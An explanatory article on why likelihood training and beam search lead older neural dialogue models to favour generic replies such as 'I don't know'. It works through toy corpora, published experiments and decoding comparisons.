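# Why likelihood training favours generic replies such as "I don't know" in neural dialogue models, and how overfitting can make responses more varied

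## What is a neural dialogue model, and what is the generic-reply problem?

A neural dialogue model is a neural network that takes in a message, or a stretch of conversation, and produces a reply one word at a time. It learns from records of human conversations. Many of these models answer a wide range of messages with the same few safe phrases, especially "I don't know" and "I'm sorry". Researchers call these generic replies because they fit almost any message and contain little information.

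ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, searched the user's sentence for a keyword and applied a hand-written rule to turn the sentence into an answer. Later systems looked for a similar conversation in a database and copied the reply. In 2011 Alan Ritter and colleagues treated replying as a form of machine translation, with the message as the sentence to be translated. The Stanford thesis *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) reviews this history and explains why the analogy fails. A word in a French sentence usually has a counterpart in the English one, whereas a reply depends on the meaning of the whole message. Neural networks displaced these older methods around 2015.

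The neural chatbots of that period have since been replaced too. They were small networks trained mostly on dialogue. Today's assistants start from far larger networks, which developers train first on text of every kind, then on example answers and on judgements of which answers people prefer. The older systems are still worth studying because most had a single training objective, whose side effects are easy to see.

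### How the model assigns a probability to a reply

The standard design was the sequence-to-sequence model, which Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2014. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) applied it to conversation and illustrated it with letters. Suppose one person says "ABC" and the other answers "WXYZ". The network takes in A, B and C in turn, then an end-of-message marker. Its internal state, a long list of numbers, then summarises the message. From that state it produces W, takes W as its next input, produces X, and continues until it produces an end marker.

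The units are tokens: words, punctuation marks or special markers. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. If x is the message and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This factoring is exact, because the chain rule of probability applies to any sequence. Each token's probability depends on the message and on every token before it.

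### What the models learned from

Training needs pairs, each with a message and the reply that a person gave. Four sources supplied most of them.

Vinyals and Le trained on 62 million sentences from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. Subtitles do not name the speaker, so Vinyals and Le assumed that each sentence answers the one before. Every sentence therefore appears twice, once as a reply and once as a message, and some "replies" are the same character still talking. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) made the same assumption for training in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, but they thought the data too unreliable for testing and took their test pairs from film scripts that name the speakers.

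The Cornell Movie-Dialogs corpus is smaller and cleaner. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011) built it for *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, a study of how speakers echo one another's style, and drew 220,579 exchanges from the scripts of 617 films. In one exchange from *The Getaway*, the message is "At least you were outside" and the reply begins "It doesn't make much difference where you are". Csáky (2019) explains in *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* that a conversation of three turns yields two pairs, because the middle turn is the reply in the first pair and the message in the second.

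Li, Su and colleagues (2017) collected the 13,118 conversations in *DailyDialog* from websites where learners of English practise. The conversations average about eight turns, and the language is tidy. A typical exchange is "I'm worried about something", answered by "What's that?"

In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015), Sordoni, Galley and colleagues collected 127 million triples of Twitter posts from three months of 2012 and kept 29 million after filtering. In each triple, one user posts, a second user answers, and the first user replies. The model has to predict the third post from the first two. In one example from their data, the message "good night best friend, I love you" gets the reply "I love you too, good night best friend".

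### The loss, perplexity and overfitting

Likelihood training adjusts the network so that it gives the highest possible probability to the replies people actually wrote. In practice researchers minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, known as the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

During training, the network receives the true earlier tokens of the reply at each step, even if it would have produced different ones. For example, the human reply to "What are you doing?" might be "Going home". If the network gives "Going" a probability of 0.1, "home" 0.2 and the end marker 0.5, the whole reply has a probability of 0.01. The negative logarithms of the three probabilities are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.69, so the loss is their sum, about 4.61, or 1.54 per token.

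Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Here it is about 4.6, so the network's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Real values are higher. A basic sequence-to-sequence model had a test loss of 4.024 on DailyDialog, or a perplexity of about 56. Lower perplexity is better, but the comparison is valid only between models tested on the same text. Vinyals and Le reached 8 on IT helpdesk chats and 17 on film subtitles, and much of the difference is due to how repetitive helpdesk chats are.

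A network with millions of adjustable numbers can also memorise its training pairs. To detect this, researchers hold some conversations out of training and periodically measure the loss on them, called the validation loss. At first it falls along with the training loss. If it then begins to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the network is overfitting, meaning it is fitting details of the training conversations that do not carry over to new ones. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest validation loss. Sordoni and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss rose. Csáky trained a model on the Cornell corpus for 350,000 steps, but it overfitted so quickly that he took its validation scores from step 20,000.

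### How the model picks its reply

The trained network can assign a probability to any reply. Choosing which reply to show the user is a separate step, and there are three common methods for it.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast, but it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose that after "What are you doing?" the most likely first token is "I'm", with a probability of 0.4, and the second most likely is "Nothing", with 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "I'm". But if the reply ends after "Nothing" with a probability of 0.9, "Nothing" as a complete reply has a probability of 0.27. After "I'm", the probability is spread over "going", "working", "waiting" and many other words, none of them above 0.25, so no reply that begins with "I'm" can have a probability above 0.10.

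Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial replies at each step. With a beam of size K, it extends each of the K partial replies with its K most likely next tokens, then keeps the best K of the K × K candidates. In the example, a beam of two would be enough to find "Nothing". That reply is the mode of the distribution, meaning its most probable output, even though the other replies have a combined probability of 73%.

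Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. It would produce "Nothing" in about 27% of attempts and some sentence beginning with "I'm" in about 40%. Csáky reports the common view at the time that sampling gave worse results than taking the most likely word. Most early chatbots used greedy decoding or beam search.

### The first reports

Sordoni and colleagues noted briefly that their system's outputs tended to be "generic or commonplace", though often plausible in context. When asked what it had been up to, the system answered "that's good! nothing much just listening to music and you?" Its replies were also shorter than human ones, at about 9 tokens compared with 11.5. This is weak evidence against neural generation as such, because an older translation system proposed the candidate replies and the neural network only helped to rank them.

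Vinyals and Le let the network write its own replies, and by the measures of the day their chatbot was a success. Its perplexity on held-out subtitles was 17, against 28 for a conventional model that predicts each word from the few words before it. Four human judges also compared its answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a chatbot that Vinyals and Le describe as rule-based. At least three of the four preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. But Vinyals and Le conceded that their chatbot gave only "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers". When asked the purpose of emotions, it replied "i don't know", and when asked what it liked to talk about, it replied "nothing".

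Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, believed they were the first to discuss the generic-reply problem in detail. They trained on three-turn exchanges from film scripts and used beam search to approximate the most probable third turn. Most of the results were generic replies such as "I don't know" and "I'm sorry". For example, when a character asks "what's the matter, honey?", the model replies "i don't know". The film's own reply, "oh", is hardly more informative. People often give dull replies too, so the problem only shows in how often the model repeats the same ones. It did not occur when Serban and colleagues sampled from the same model, a finding that became important later.

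By 2018 there was a body of research on this fault, which Jiang and de Rijke (2018) called the low-diversity problem in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*. They meant that a chatbot's replies to different messages vary too little, which can happen even if it never repeats itself within a sentence.

### Where the specific replies rank

Li, Galley and colleagues looked further down the list of candidate replies. They trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, ran beam search with a beam size of 200, and scored each candidate by its average log-probability, where scores closer to zero rank higher.

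| Message | Top-ranked reply | A more specific reply lower down |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86) | I'm going home. (−1.09) |
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91) | My name is Robert. (−1.55) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79) | Twenty-five. (−1.64) |

For the question about age, the scores correspond to a typical probability of 0.45 per token for "I don't know" and 0.19 for "Twenty-five". Even "I'm fine", which does not answer the question, scored −1.06, higher than every age in the table. For the name question, the second- and third-ranked replies were "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir."

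Li and colleagues picked the specific replies by hand, so the table doesn't show how many other candidates scored in between. The gap is also much narrower for "What are you doing?" than for the other two questions. Still, the candidates included sensible answers to all three questions. The network had learned that "My name is Robert" can follow a question about someone's name, but it scored that reply lower than a refusal to answer.

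In the subtitles that Li and colleagues used to train their model, 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". But 32% of the replies the model generated for the film-script test were one of four strings: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know", and "I don't know what you are talking about". The second figure covers four phrases and the first only one, but that difference could not explain so large a gap. Li and colleagues thought that an occasional generic answer might pass unnoticed, but that a chatbot which always gave one would seem uncooperative. They blamed the likelihood objective, at least in part, and proposed choosing replies with a different objective, maximum mutual information, which favours replies tied to the message.

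This is puzzling because the training had worked. The loss went down, and held-out human replies became more probable under the neural models than under the older ones. In Serban and colleagues' experiments, the best neural model had about half the perplexity of the best conventional one (26.8 against 53.3), yet most of its beam-search replies were still generic. Vinyals and Le said in their abstract that they were "optimizing the wrong objective function", but they did not show how a better fit to human conversation could lead to replies that people seldom give. Perplexity measures the probability a model assigns to what a person said, whereas the user sees a reply that a search procedure has picked from the model's distribution. A model can therefore have low perplexity even if the reply picked is nearly always "I don't know".

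## Why does maximising likelihood favour "I don't know"?

Likelihood training rewards a network for matching how often people give each reply. A generic reply can be the most frequent single answer to a message even when nine people in ten say something else. A network that has learned those frequencies exactly will rank the generic reply first.

### A toy corpus

Suppose "What are you doing?" appears 100 times in the training data. Ten people replied "I don't know". The other ninety gave specific replies, but they were doing different things, so there are 45 different specific replies, each given by two people. "I don't know" makes up 10% of the replies, and each specific reply makes up 2%.

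Here is the average loss per reply for four possible models, in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural).

| Model | Probability of "I don't know" | Probability of each specific reply | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always predicts "I don't know" | 99% | 0.02% | 7.57 |
| Nearly rules out "I don't know" | 1% | 2.2% | 3.90 |
| Treats all 46 replies alike | 2.17% | 2.17% | 3.83 |
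| Matches the human shares | 10% | 2% | 3.75 |

The last model has the lowest loss, and no other model could do better. If p stands for the human shares and q for the model's probabilities, then

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the human replies, measures how unpredictable those replies are, and training cannot reduce it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human shares. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

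So the best possible model gives "I don't know" a probability of exactly 10%, matching the share of people who gave that reply. That reply is still five times as probable as any other, so a chatbot that always shows its most probable reply will answer "I don't know" every time, although 90% of people said something specific. In the table, this model's loss is 3.75 nats, only 0.08 lower than that of a model that gives every reply the same probability.

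Variation in wording adds to the problem. Suppose that 20 of the 45 specific replies are different ways of saying that the speaker is going home. Together they have a probability of 40%, four times that of "I don't know". But the network scores each string of words separately, so each of the 20 wordings has only 2%. The probability of a stock phrase is not split up this way, because people nearly always word it the same.

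The generic reply's share could be much smaller than 10%. At the 0.45% that Li and colleagues found in film subtitles, "I don't know" would still be the most likely reply to any message whose specific replies were each rarer than about 1 in 220.

### One-to-many and many-to-one

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, name two properties of conversation that help explain this preference. The one-to-many problem is that a message such as "What did you do today?" has many suitable replies with different meanings, so no specific reply gets much probability. The many-to-one problem is that a reply such as "I don't know" follows a large and varied set of messages, so it can be the most likely reply to many of them. A specific reply such as "Twenty-five" can be the most likely only when someone has asked for a number.

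Translation has much less of either. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example message "I would add Metropolis to the list". Two French translations of it differ in a verb form. The six replies listed in the paper cover the speaker's love of the film, its background art, its director, whether it comes from a book, and an actress on the set.

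In real corpora, unlike the toy one, most messages occur with only one reply. DailyDialog has about 72,000 different messages, and Csaky and colleagues found that 60,000 of them have a single reply. In the Chinese social-media data that Wu and colleagues used, the share was 70% of training messages. Taken literally, this means a network could lower its training loss by memorising which reply goes with which message.

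But a network has to predict replies to messages it has never seen, which it does by treating similar messages alike. When Csaky and colleagues grouped DailyDialog messages by meaning, one group contained "hi craig ! how are you ?" and more than twenty variants with other names or slightly different words. Even if each variant has only one recorded reply, the group as a whole has many. The effect of the one-to-many problem on a network therefore depends on how finely the network distinguishes messages, which training can change.

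### How much the message helps

The best model of the toy corpus represents exactly which replies go with the corpus's one message. Real networks have to learn which replies go with a message, and learning this badly is a second cause of generic replies.

Extend the corpus to 100 equally common messages. Each has its own 45 specific replies at 2%, and "I don't know" follows every message 10% of the time. A model that ignored the message could do no better than predict the overall frequency of each reply, which is 10% for "I don't know" and 0.02% for each of the 4,500 specific replies. Its loss would be H(Y), the entropy of replies when the message is unknown, which comes to 7.90 nats. A perfect model would reach H(Y|X), the entropy that remains once the message is known, which is still 3.75 nats. The gap is the mutual information between message and reply:

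I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In this corpus the gap is about 4.1 nats. A model closes it by learning about the message, and all of the improvement comes from the specific replies, because "I don't know" has a probability of 10% in both models. In the perfect model, "I don't know" is 5 times as probable as each reply that fits the message. In the model that ignores the message, it is 500 times as probable.

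A small change to the corpus separates this cause from the first one. If "I don't know" follows each message only 1% of the time, each specific reply rises to 2.2%, and a perfect model ranks the specific replies first. A model that ignores the message still ranks "I don't know" first, giving it 1% and each specific reply 0.022%. A blend of the two models starts to favour the specific replies when the perfect model makes up about 45% of the mixture. Better learning would therefore cure generic replies in this corpus, but not in the earlier one, where "I don't know" is the most likely reply even under a perfect model.

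To measure how much chatbots use the conversation so far, including the message they are answering, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained three small networks normally and then damaged the conversation history at test time, in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* On DailyDialog, removing the last utterance, which is the message the reply answers, raised the perplexity of a transformer (a network that relates all the words of its input to one another directly) by 2.43, from 28.73. That is an increase of about 0.08 nats per token on a loss of 3.36. The same change raised the perplexity of two recurrent networks, which read the text word by word, by 5.08 from 32.90 and by 4.84 from 29.65. Shuffling the words inside every utterance raised the transformer's perplexity by only 0.15. In one example, a recurrent network replied "How much is it?" both to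 a conversation about a silk coat and to the same conversation with its words scrambled.

These increases do not measure the mutual information. The earlier turns could still reveal the topic, so the model had not lost all the context. However, Sankar and colleagues did not retrain the networks on damaged input, and a model designed to work without the message might have done better. The same kinds of network could use the history when a task required it. In a game where two players work out which friend they have in common, cutting the history to its last utterance raised one network's perplexity from 10.60 to about 43. In everyday chat, grammar and the preceding words of the reply already narrow down much of what comes next, whatever the message was.

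When asked "How old are you?", the model that Li and colleagues trained preferred "I'm fine" to any age. People hardly ever give that answer, so the model is unlikely to have been matching how often people give each reply to that question. A model that makes little use of the message and relies heavily on how common each reply is overall would also behave this way.

Several researchers have proposed reasons why the specific part is hard to learn. Liu et al. (2018), in *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, argue that terms with generic patterns dominate the loss. A phrase that recurs thousands of times trains the network consistently, whereas the network may see a specific reply only once. Jiang and de Rijke point to the basic sequence-to-sequence model, in which the message enters as the starting state of the part that writes the reply, and its influence can fade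 with each new word. Attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at the message while it writes, reduces this problem, but Jiang and de Rijke cite researchers who argue that standard attention focuses on too few parts of the message.

Olabiyi, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Bootstrapping for Dialogue Model Training*, report that in film dialogue and technical support chats, words near the beginning and end of a reply are easier to predict than those in the middle. They argue that a model can achieve low overall entropy by fitting these easy regions, which leads to short, generic replies. This doesn't fully explain what happens during training, because the loss also counts every word in the middle. But it helps explain why a trained model gives short replies high probability. A reply that goes almost straight from a stock opening to its end skips the unpredictable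 middle, where a longer reply loses most of its probability.

Jiang and de Rijke suggest another possible cause, over-confidence, meaning that the network gives too much probability to its top-ranked next word. They plotted a model's word probabilities for one message and found that the highest probability tended to grow from step to step. But a well-calibrated model would show some of this too, because "know" really is likely after "I don't". Over-confidence is also not necessary for the problem to occur, since the model of the toy corpus has exactly the right probabilities and "I don't know" is still its most likely reply. Jiang and de Rijke knew of no published test of whether correcting over-confidence would make replies more varied.

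### Turning translation into dialogue

In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested the one-to-many explanation experimentally. Sequence-to-sequence models translate well but converse badly, and the obvious difference between the tasks is that a sentence has few correct translations but many possible replies. The researchers therefore corrupted a translation corpus to resemble dialogue in this respect and checked whether the translations became short and dull.

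They took 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences and shuffled the German sentences in part of the corpus, so each English sentence there had a random German partner. They trained the same network with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pairs shuffled. For comparison, they trained a chatbot of almost the same design on the 221,000 exchanges of the Cornell film corpus. All the systems used beam search with a beam size of 12.

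The table gives their results. Word rarity is the average negative log-probability of the output's words, based on how often each appears in the training data, so a lower figure means more common words. Entropy measures how widely the whole set of outputs spreads over the vocabulary. BLEU measures overlap with human text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Text | Length in words | Share of human length | Word rarity | Entropy | BLEU |
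|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 21.47 | 100% | 11.4 | 10.2 | – |
| Model, no shuffling | 21.24 | 98.9% | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| Model, 25% shuffled | 21.02 | 97.9% | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| Model, 50% shuffled | 20.73 | 96.6% | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| Model, 75% shuffled | 19.89 | 92.6% | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| Model, 100% shuffled | 15.88 | 74.0% | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.024 |
| Human film replies | 14.40 | 100% | 8.79 | 8.91 | – |
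| Chatbot | 11.70 | 81.3% | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |

All the measures fall with every increase in shuffling, and they are also lower for the chatbot's replies than for human ones. Since the network and its settings stayed the same, the shuffling must have caused the change. This is good evidence that the relation between input and output in the training data can by itself make a model's text shorter and plainer.

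It is less clear which property of dialogue the shuffling reproduces. Entropy falls by only 0.59 as the share of shuffled pairs rises from 0 to 75%, then by 4.93 between 75% and 100%. The toy corpus suggests why. With 75% of the pairs shuffled, an English sentence still has a 25% chance of being next to its own translation, and the remaining 75% is spread over millions of unrelated German sentences, so the correct translation is still easily the best guess. With all the pairs shuffled, the English sentence contains no information about the German one (their mutual information is zero), so the model can learn only how frequent German sentences are.

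The final step therefore strongly demonstrates the second cause, the missing link between message and reply. It imitates the first less closely, because the many acceptable answers to "What are you doing?" all respond to that question, while a shuffled German sentence is unrelated to the English sentence it is paired with. Some dialogue data does contain such mismatched pairs, as film subtitles do when one character speaks two lines in a row.

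The chatbot's shortfall in entropy is 0.99, between 0.81 for the model with 75% shuffling and 5.74 for the fully shuffled one. The length of its responses also falls between those two. Its word rarity is closer to that of human text than the 75% model's is, with a shortfall of 0.71 against 0.8. So real dialogue looks much more like heavily shuffled data than like random data. But the film corpus is about 26 times smaller than the translation corpus, which may account for some of the chatbot's dullness.

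Wei and colleagues call the poor alignment of messages and replies one possible cause, and they concede that no altered translation corpus can fully recreate dialogue. In good translation models, the network's internal state tracks how many words it has processed, which helps it to stop at the right length. A linear prediction of word position from the state of the part that writes the output accounted for 87% of the variation in normal translation but only 17% in dialogue. Partial shuffling lowered the figure to between 62% and 72%, as they expected, but full shuffling brought it back up to 85%, which they could not explain. Perhaps counting words is easy for a network that writes nearly the same sentence every time, as the very low entropy suggests this one does, but they did not test this. They also inferred from word statistics that the translations had become less meaningful, without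 asking people to judge them.

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, came closer to the one-to-many problem by keeping every pair correct but cutting off the end of the source sentence. They trained separate translation models on full German or Chinese sentences, on the first 90% of each sentence, on the first 80%, and so on down to nothing. When the input is only the German for "A few years ago", many different English sentences fit it.

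As the model was given less of the source sentence, the translations found by beam search grew shorter and, in Riley and Chiang's judgement, more boring. One source sentence describes how Peter Skillman introduced a design challenge at a TED conference. From the full sentence, the model produced his name and the design competition. From the first 40%, it produced "at TED, I'm going to tell you a little bit about this". With no source at all, it produced another stock line from a speech. Riley and Chiang judged boredom by reading examples, and the repetition they measured was within a sentence, which is a different fault from giving the same reply to different messages.

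Riley and Chiang also tested whether a wide spread of probability is enough to cause these faults. They used label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct next word to all the other words during training. It made the models' predictions much less concentrated but had almost no effect on the length or repetitiveness of what beam search found. This fits the toy corpus, where the problem is that one shared reply is more probable than each of the many rare ones. Adding a little probability to everything leaves that order mostly intact. Riley and Chiang noticed that their models failed in the same ways as a model based only on word frequency, and suggested that the networks were "still insufficiently sensitive to context". Random samples from the same models did not become shorter or more repetitive, so the choice of decoding method matters.

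Tasks with fewer acceptable answers give the opposite result. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same type of network for both. They measured ambiguity by how much several human answers to the same input differed, and found that corrections differed less than translations. For grammar, the model put an average of about 40% of its probability on a single correction, and the most probable output was usually a good one. For translation, the most probable output was often inadequate. They did not test dialogue, but its replies vary more than translations do, so the most probable reply should be even less reliable.

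### Choosing words and putting them in order

Wu and colleagues tried to derive the preference for generic replies from the loss itself. They call them universal replies. If S(y) is the set of words in reply y, without their order, then

−log p(y | x) = −log p(S(y) | x) − log p(y | S(y), x)

The first term is the loss from selecting the right words, and the second is the loss from arranging them. The equation is exact because a reply determines its own set of words. The argument is that selection favours common words and that arrangement does not depend on the message.

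For selection, they assume that the words of a reply are independent once the message is known. The best probability for each word then rises with how often it occurs across all the replies to that message. Among the six replies about *Metropolis*, "film", "is" and "a" each occur in three and "director" in one, so the model should favour the first three. The printed derivation mistakenly counts each word once, however many replies contain it, which would make it best to give all the words the same probability. Counting a word once for every reply that contains it corrects the mistake and supports their conclusion.

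The independence assumption is harder to fix. Suppose that half the replies to a message are "going home" and the other half "watching films". If words were independent, "going films" would be as probable as "going home". But a sequence-to-sequence model predicts each word from the words before it, so after "going" it can give "home" nearly all the probability. It can learn the frequencies of whole replies, in which case common words have no special advantage. The argument applies best to the first word of the reply, because no earlier words in the reply help predict it and an opening such as "I" gets probability from many different replies.

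To analyse word order, Wu and colleagues use Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. They take the word of rank i to have a frequency of 0.1/i. They call a reply universal if all its words are among the t most common, with t above 1,000, and assume that the number of messages such a reply follows grows with the size of the corpus. They conclude that once the words are known, their order depends almost entirely on grammar and hardly at all on the message.

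Here too the proof contains an error. It implies that at least T × ln(t + 1) of the T words in a reply are among the t most common. With t at 1,000, a ten-word reply would contain at least 69 such words. Restoring the missing factor of 0.1 lowers this to about seven, which is reasonable. The definition is a bigger problem, because the proof requires every reply built from common words to fit thousands of messages. "My father wants to go home" consists of common words but does not fit that many.

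The conclusion about word order may well be true anyway. Someone who knows that a reply consists of "home", "going" and "I'm" can put the words in order without seeing the message. But this explains little about generic replies, because the model has already chosen "I", "don't" and "know" before word order matters. The part of the analysis that still holds is the broader point that when a message has many possible replies, each gets little probability. That point doesn't depend on independent words or Zipf's law.

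Wu and colleagues' data does not settle the matter. When their basic model's replies shared words with the human replies, 68.7% of the shared words were among the 1,000 most common. Their own version of Zipf's law predicts about 70% for any text, so this is not clear evidence of a bias towards common words. They also used the analysis to design a ranking penalty against irrelevant replies. The penalty's results depend on how it affects the model, so they cannot show that the derivation was correct.

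### Does the model average the replies?

Another common explanation is that the model averages the possible replies. Csáky presents this as his own presumption. He argues that if a message has several replies with different meanings, the loss makes the model learn their average. Researchers represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers, so the average of several replies is a point in the same space. He suggests that this point is close to the safe, generic answers. Csáky and colleagues repeat the idea in 2019, with "average" in quotation marks.

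Some losses favour the average of the correct answers. Suppose a model must predict a single number, half of the correct answers are −1 and half are +1, and the loss is the squared distance from the correct answer. The model's best prediction is 0, which is never correct. A model trained to produce one vector close to the vectors of all the human replies would have the same problem.

A model trained to maximise likelihood outputs a probability for each possible token, so it can divide that probability between answers with opposite meanings. If half the replies to "Are you coming?" are "Yes" and half are "No", the loss is lowest, at 0.69 nats, when the model gives each answer 50%. Moving 20% of the probability to "Maybe", which nobody said, would raise the loss to 0.92. Giving probability to a compromise reduces the loss only if people actually gave that reply.

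The two explanations lead to different predictions. If "I don't know" were removed from the toy corpus, a model that averaged meanings should still favour some bland reply in the middle of the other 45, while a model with the lowest loss would give "I don't know" no probability. The phrase gets 10% in that corpus because ten people said it, regardless of how close its meaning is to those of the other replies. Csáky is right that generic answers follow many different messages in the training data, but this many-to-one problem favours generic replies without any averaging.

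A real network can nevertheless fall short of the ideal division of probability in a way that resembles averaging. At each step, it computes a single vector, the hidden state, and scores every word by multiplying that vector with the word's own vector. The word vectors are the same in every context, as *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) explains, and similar words have similar vectors. This restricts which sets of probabilities the network can produce. In a well-known pattern, the vectors for king, queen, man and woman form a parallelogram, so that king plus woman equals queen plus man. If the pattern is exact, the scores obey the same equation, and therefore

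p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, illustrate the consequence with a sentence about a jester who must decide whether to bow first to the king or to the woman. Ideally, "king" and "woman" would each get a probability of 0.4 as the next word, making the left side of the equation 0.16. But "queen" and "man" would then share at most 0.2, so the right side could not exceed 0.01. In the illustration, the language model GPT-2 gives "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1, and "king" is not in its top three.

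So the model can give some probability to words whose vectors lie between those of the right answers. The restriction affects small groups of words with closely related vectors, and it applies to one word at a time, since the network computes a new hidden state after each token. It can make the model wrongly choose "queen" instead of "king", but "queen" is no more generic than "king".

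## Is the loss to blame, or the way a reply is picked from the model?

Some researchers blame most of the dullness on the practice of picking the most probable reply, rather than on likelihood training itself.

### What a perfectly trained model would say

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best average score by reporting them. A chatbot that drew its replies at random from the best model of the toy corpus would therefore say "I don't know" 10% of the time, as often as people do, instead of every time.

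Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that choosing the most probable output is the best rule when an output scores one for matching the human text exactly and zero otherwise. In the toy corpus, a chatbot that always answers "I don't know" reproduces the person's exact words 10% of the time. A chatbot that samples does so 2.8% of the time, because its random draw has to land on the same string as the person's reply. Exact-match scoring suits a spam filter, since each email has one right label, but it makes little sense for conversation.

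The proper-scoring argument covers how often a reply comes up, but it is weaker on whether the reply fits the message. In the larger toy corpus of 100 messages, a model that ignores the message would still produce "I don't know" in 10% of samples, matching the human rate, but 99% of its specific replies would belong to some other message. Sampling from this badly trained model would give users irrelevant answers instead of dull ones.

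### How much decoding multiplies a common reply

Li and colleagues found "I don't know" in 0.45% of their film subtitles. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) reports that a trained chatbot's most frequent reply, for example "I don't know", makes up around 30% of its replies. The paper used recurrent networks trained on three collections of conversations, with greedy decoding. Its detailed results vary much more than the round figure suggests.

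| Conversations | Most frequent reply among people | Most frequent reply from the chatbot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support chats | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.0 |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 10.0% | 37.4% | 3.7 |
| OpenSubtitles film subtitles | 0.47% | 20% | 43 |

Comparing 0.45% with 30% would therefore overstate the difference, because the first figure counts every subtitle that contains the phrase, including longer sentences, while the second loosely summarises whole replies from three different sources. The fair comparison is within OpenSubtitles, where the most common reply makes up 0.47% of people's replies and 20% of the chatbot's. That is still a 43-fold increase, although the most common reply may not be the same for both. The ratio is far smaller for telephone calls, probably because people on the phone also often repeat acknowledgements such as "uh-huh".

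He and Glass avoided beam search partly because its replies were much less varied than those from greedy decoding, and usually just one token long. Li and colleagues saw a smaller effect on Twitter data, where their model produced 0.107 different word pairs per word of output with a beam of 200, compared with 0.148 with greedy decoding. *A Dual Encoder Sequence to Sequence Model for Open-Domain Dialogue Modeling* (2017) reports more generic replies as the beam widened from 3 to 100. Each comparison used the same trained model, so the difference must come from the search.

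Random sampling also suggests that the way a reply is picked matters. Serban and colleagues got mostly generic replies with beam search, but random samples from the same models contained many topic-specific words and often kept to the subject. They suggested that the models had seen too little data to learn more than the most frequent utterances, and suspected that punctuation and pronouns, which made up most of the tokens, had dominated training. If the models had learned only stock phrases, however, the variety in the samples would be surprising. This variety is an impression from reading the samples, without counts or ratings, so it does not show how close they came to human replies.

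### Searching harder can make the output worse

Machine translation allows a more precise test because its outputs are easier to score. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that always finds the model's most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a translation's total probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

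For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences tested, the most probable German translation was empty: an end marker with no words before it. Beam search with a beam of 10 had a BLEU score of 30.3, while exact search, which always finds the most probable output, scored 2.1. Beam search had worked well partly because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. When the researchers forced the exact search to produce translations of the same length as the human ones, it scored 37.9 on the sentences they could test, slightly better than beam search's 37.0.

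Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, and they have a good case for empty translations. A perfect translation model should give these no probability, whereas even a perfect chatbot model gives some to "I don't know", because people do say it. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) reports that its training data contained no empty translations, and traces part of the fault to label smoothing, which lowers the probability of each correct word by about five percentage points. If the probability of each word falls from 0.90 to 0.85, a 40-word translation becomes about ten times less probable. The empty translation consists of one token, so these reductions do not accumulate.

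Eikema and Aziz replied that the mode is a poor guide to the rest of the distribution. They trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English, without label smoothing, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. Depending on the language pair, 7.2% to 29.1% of sentences held out from training received an empty translation, and those sentences received only about one in the 1,000 draws. The random translations were close to human ones in length and in how often they used particular words and word pairs. Beam-search translations were usually too short and matched the human patterns less well.

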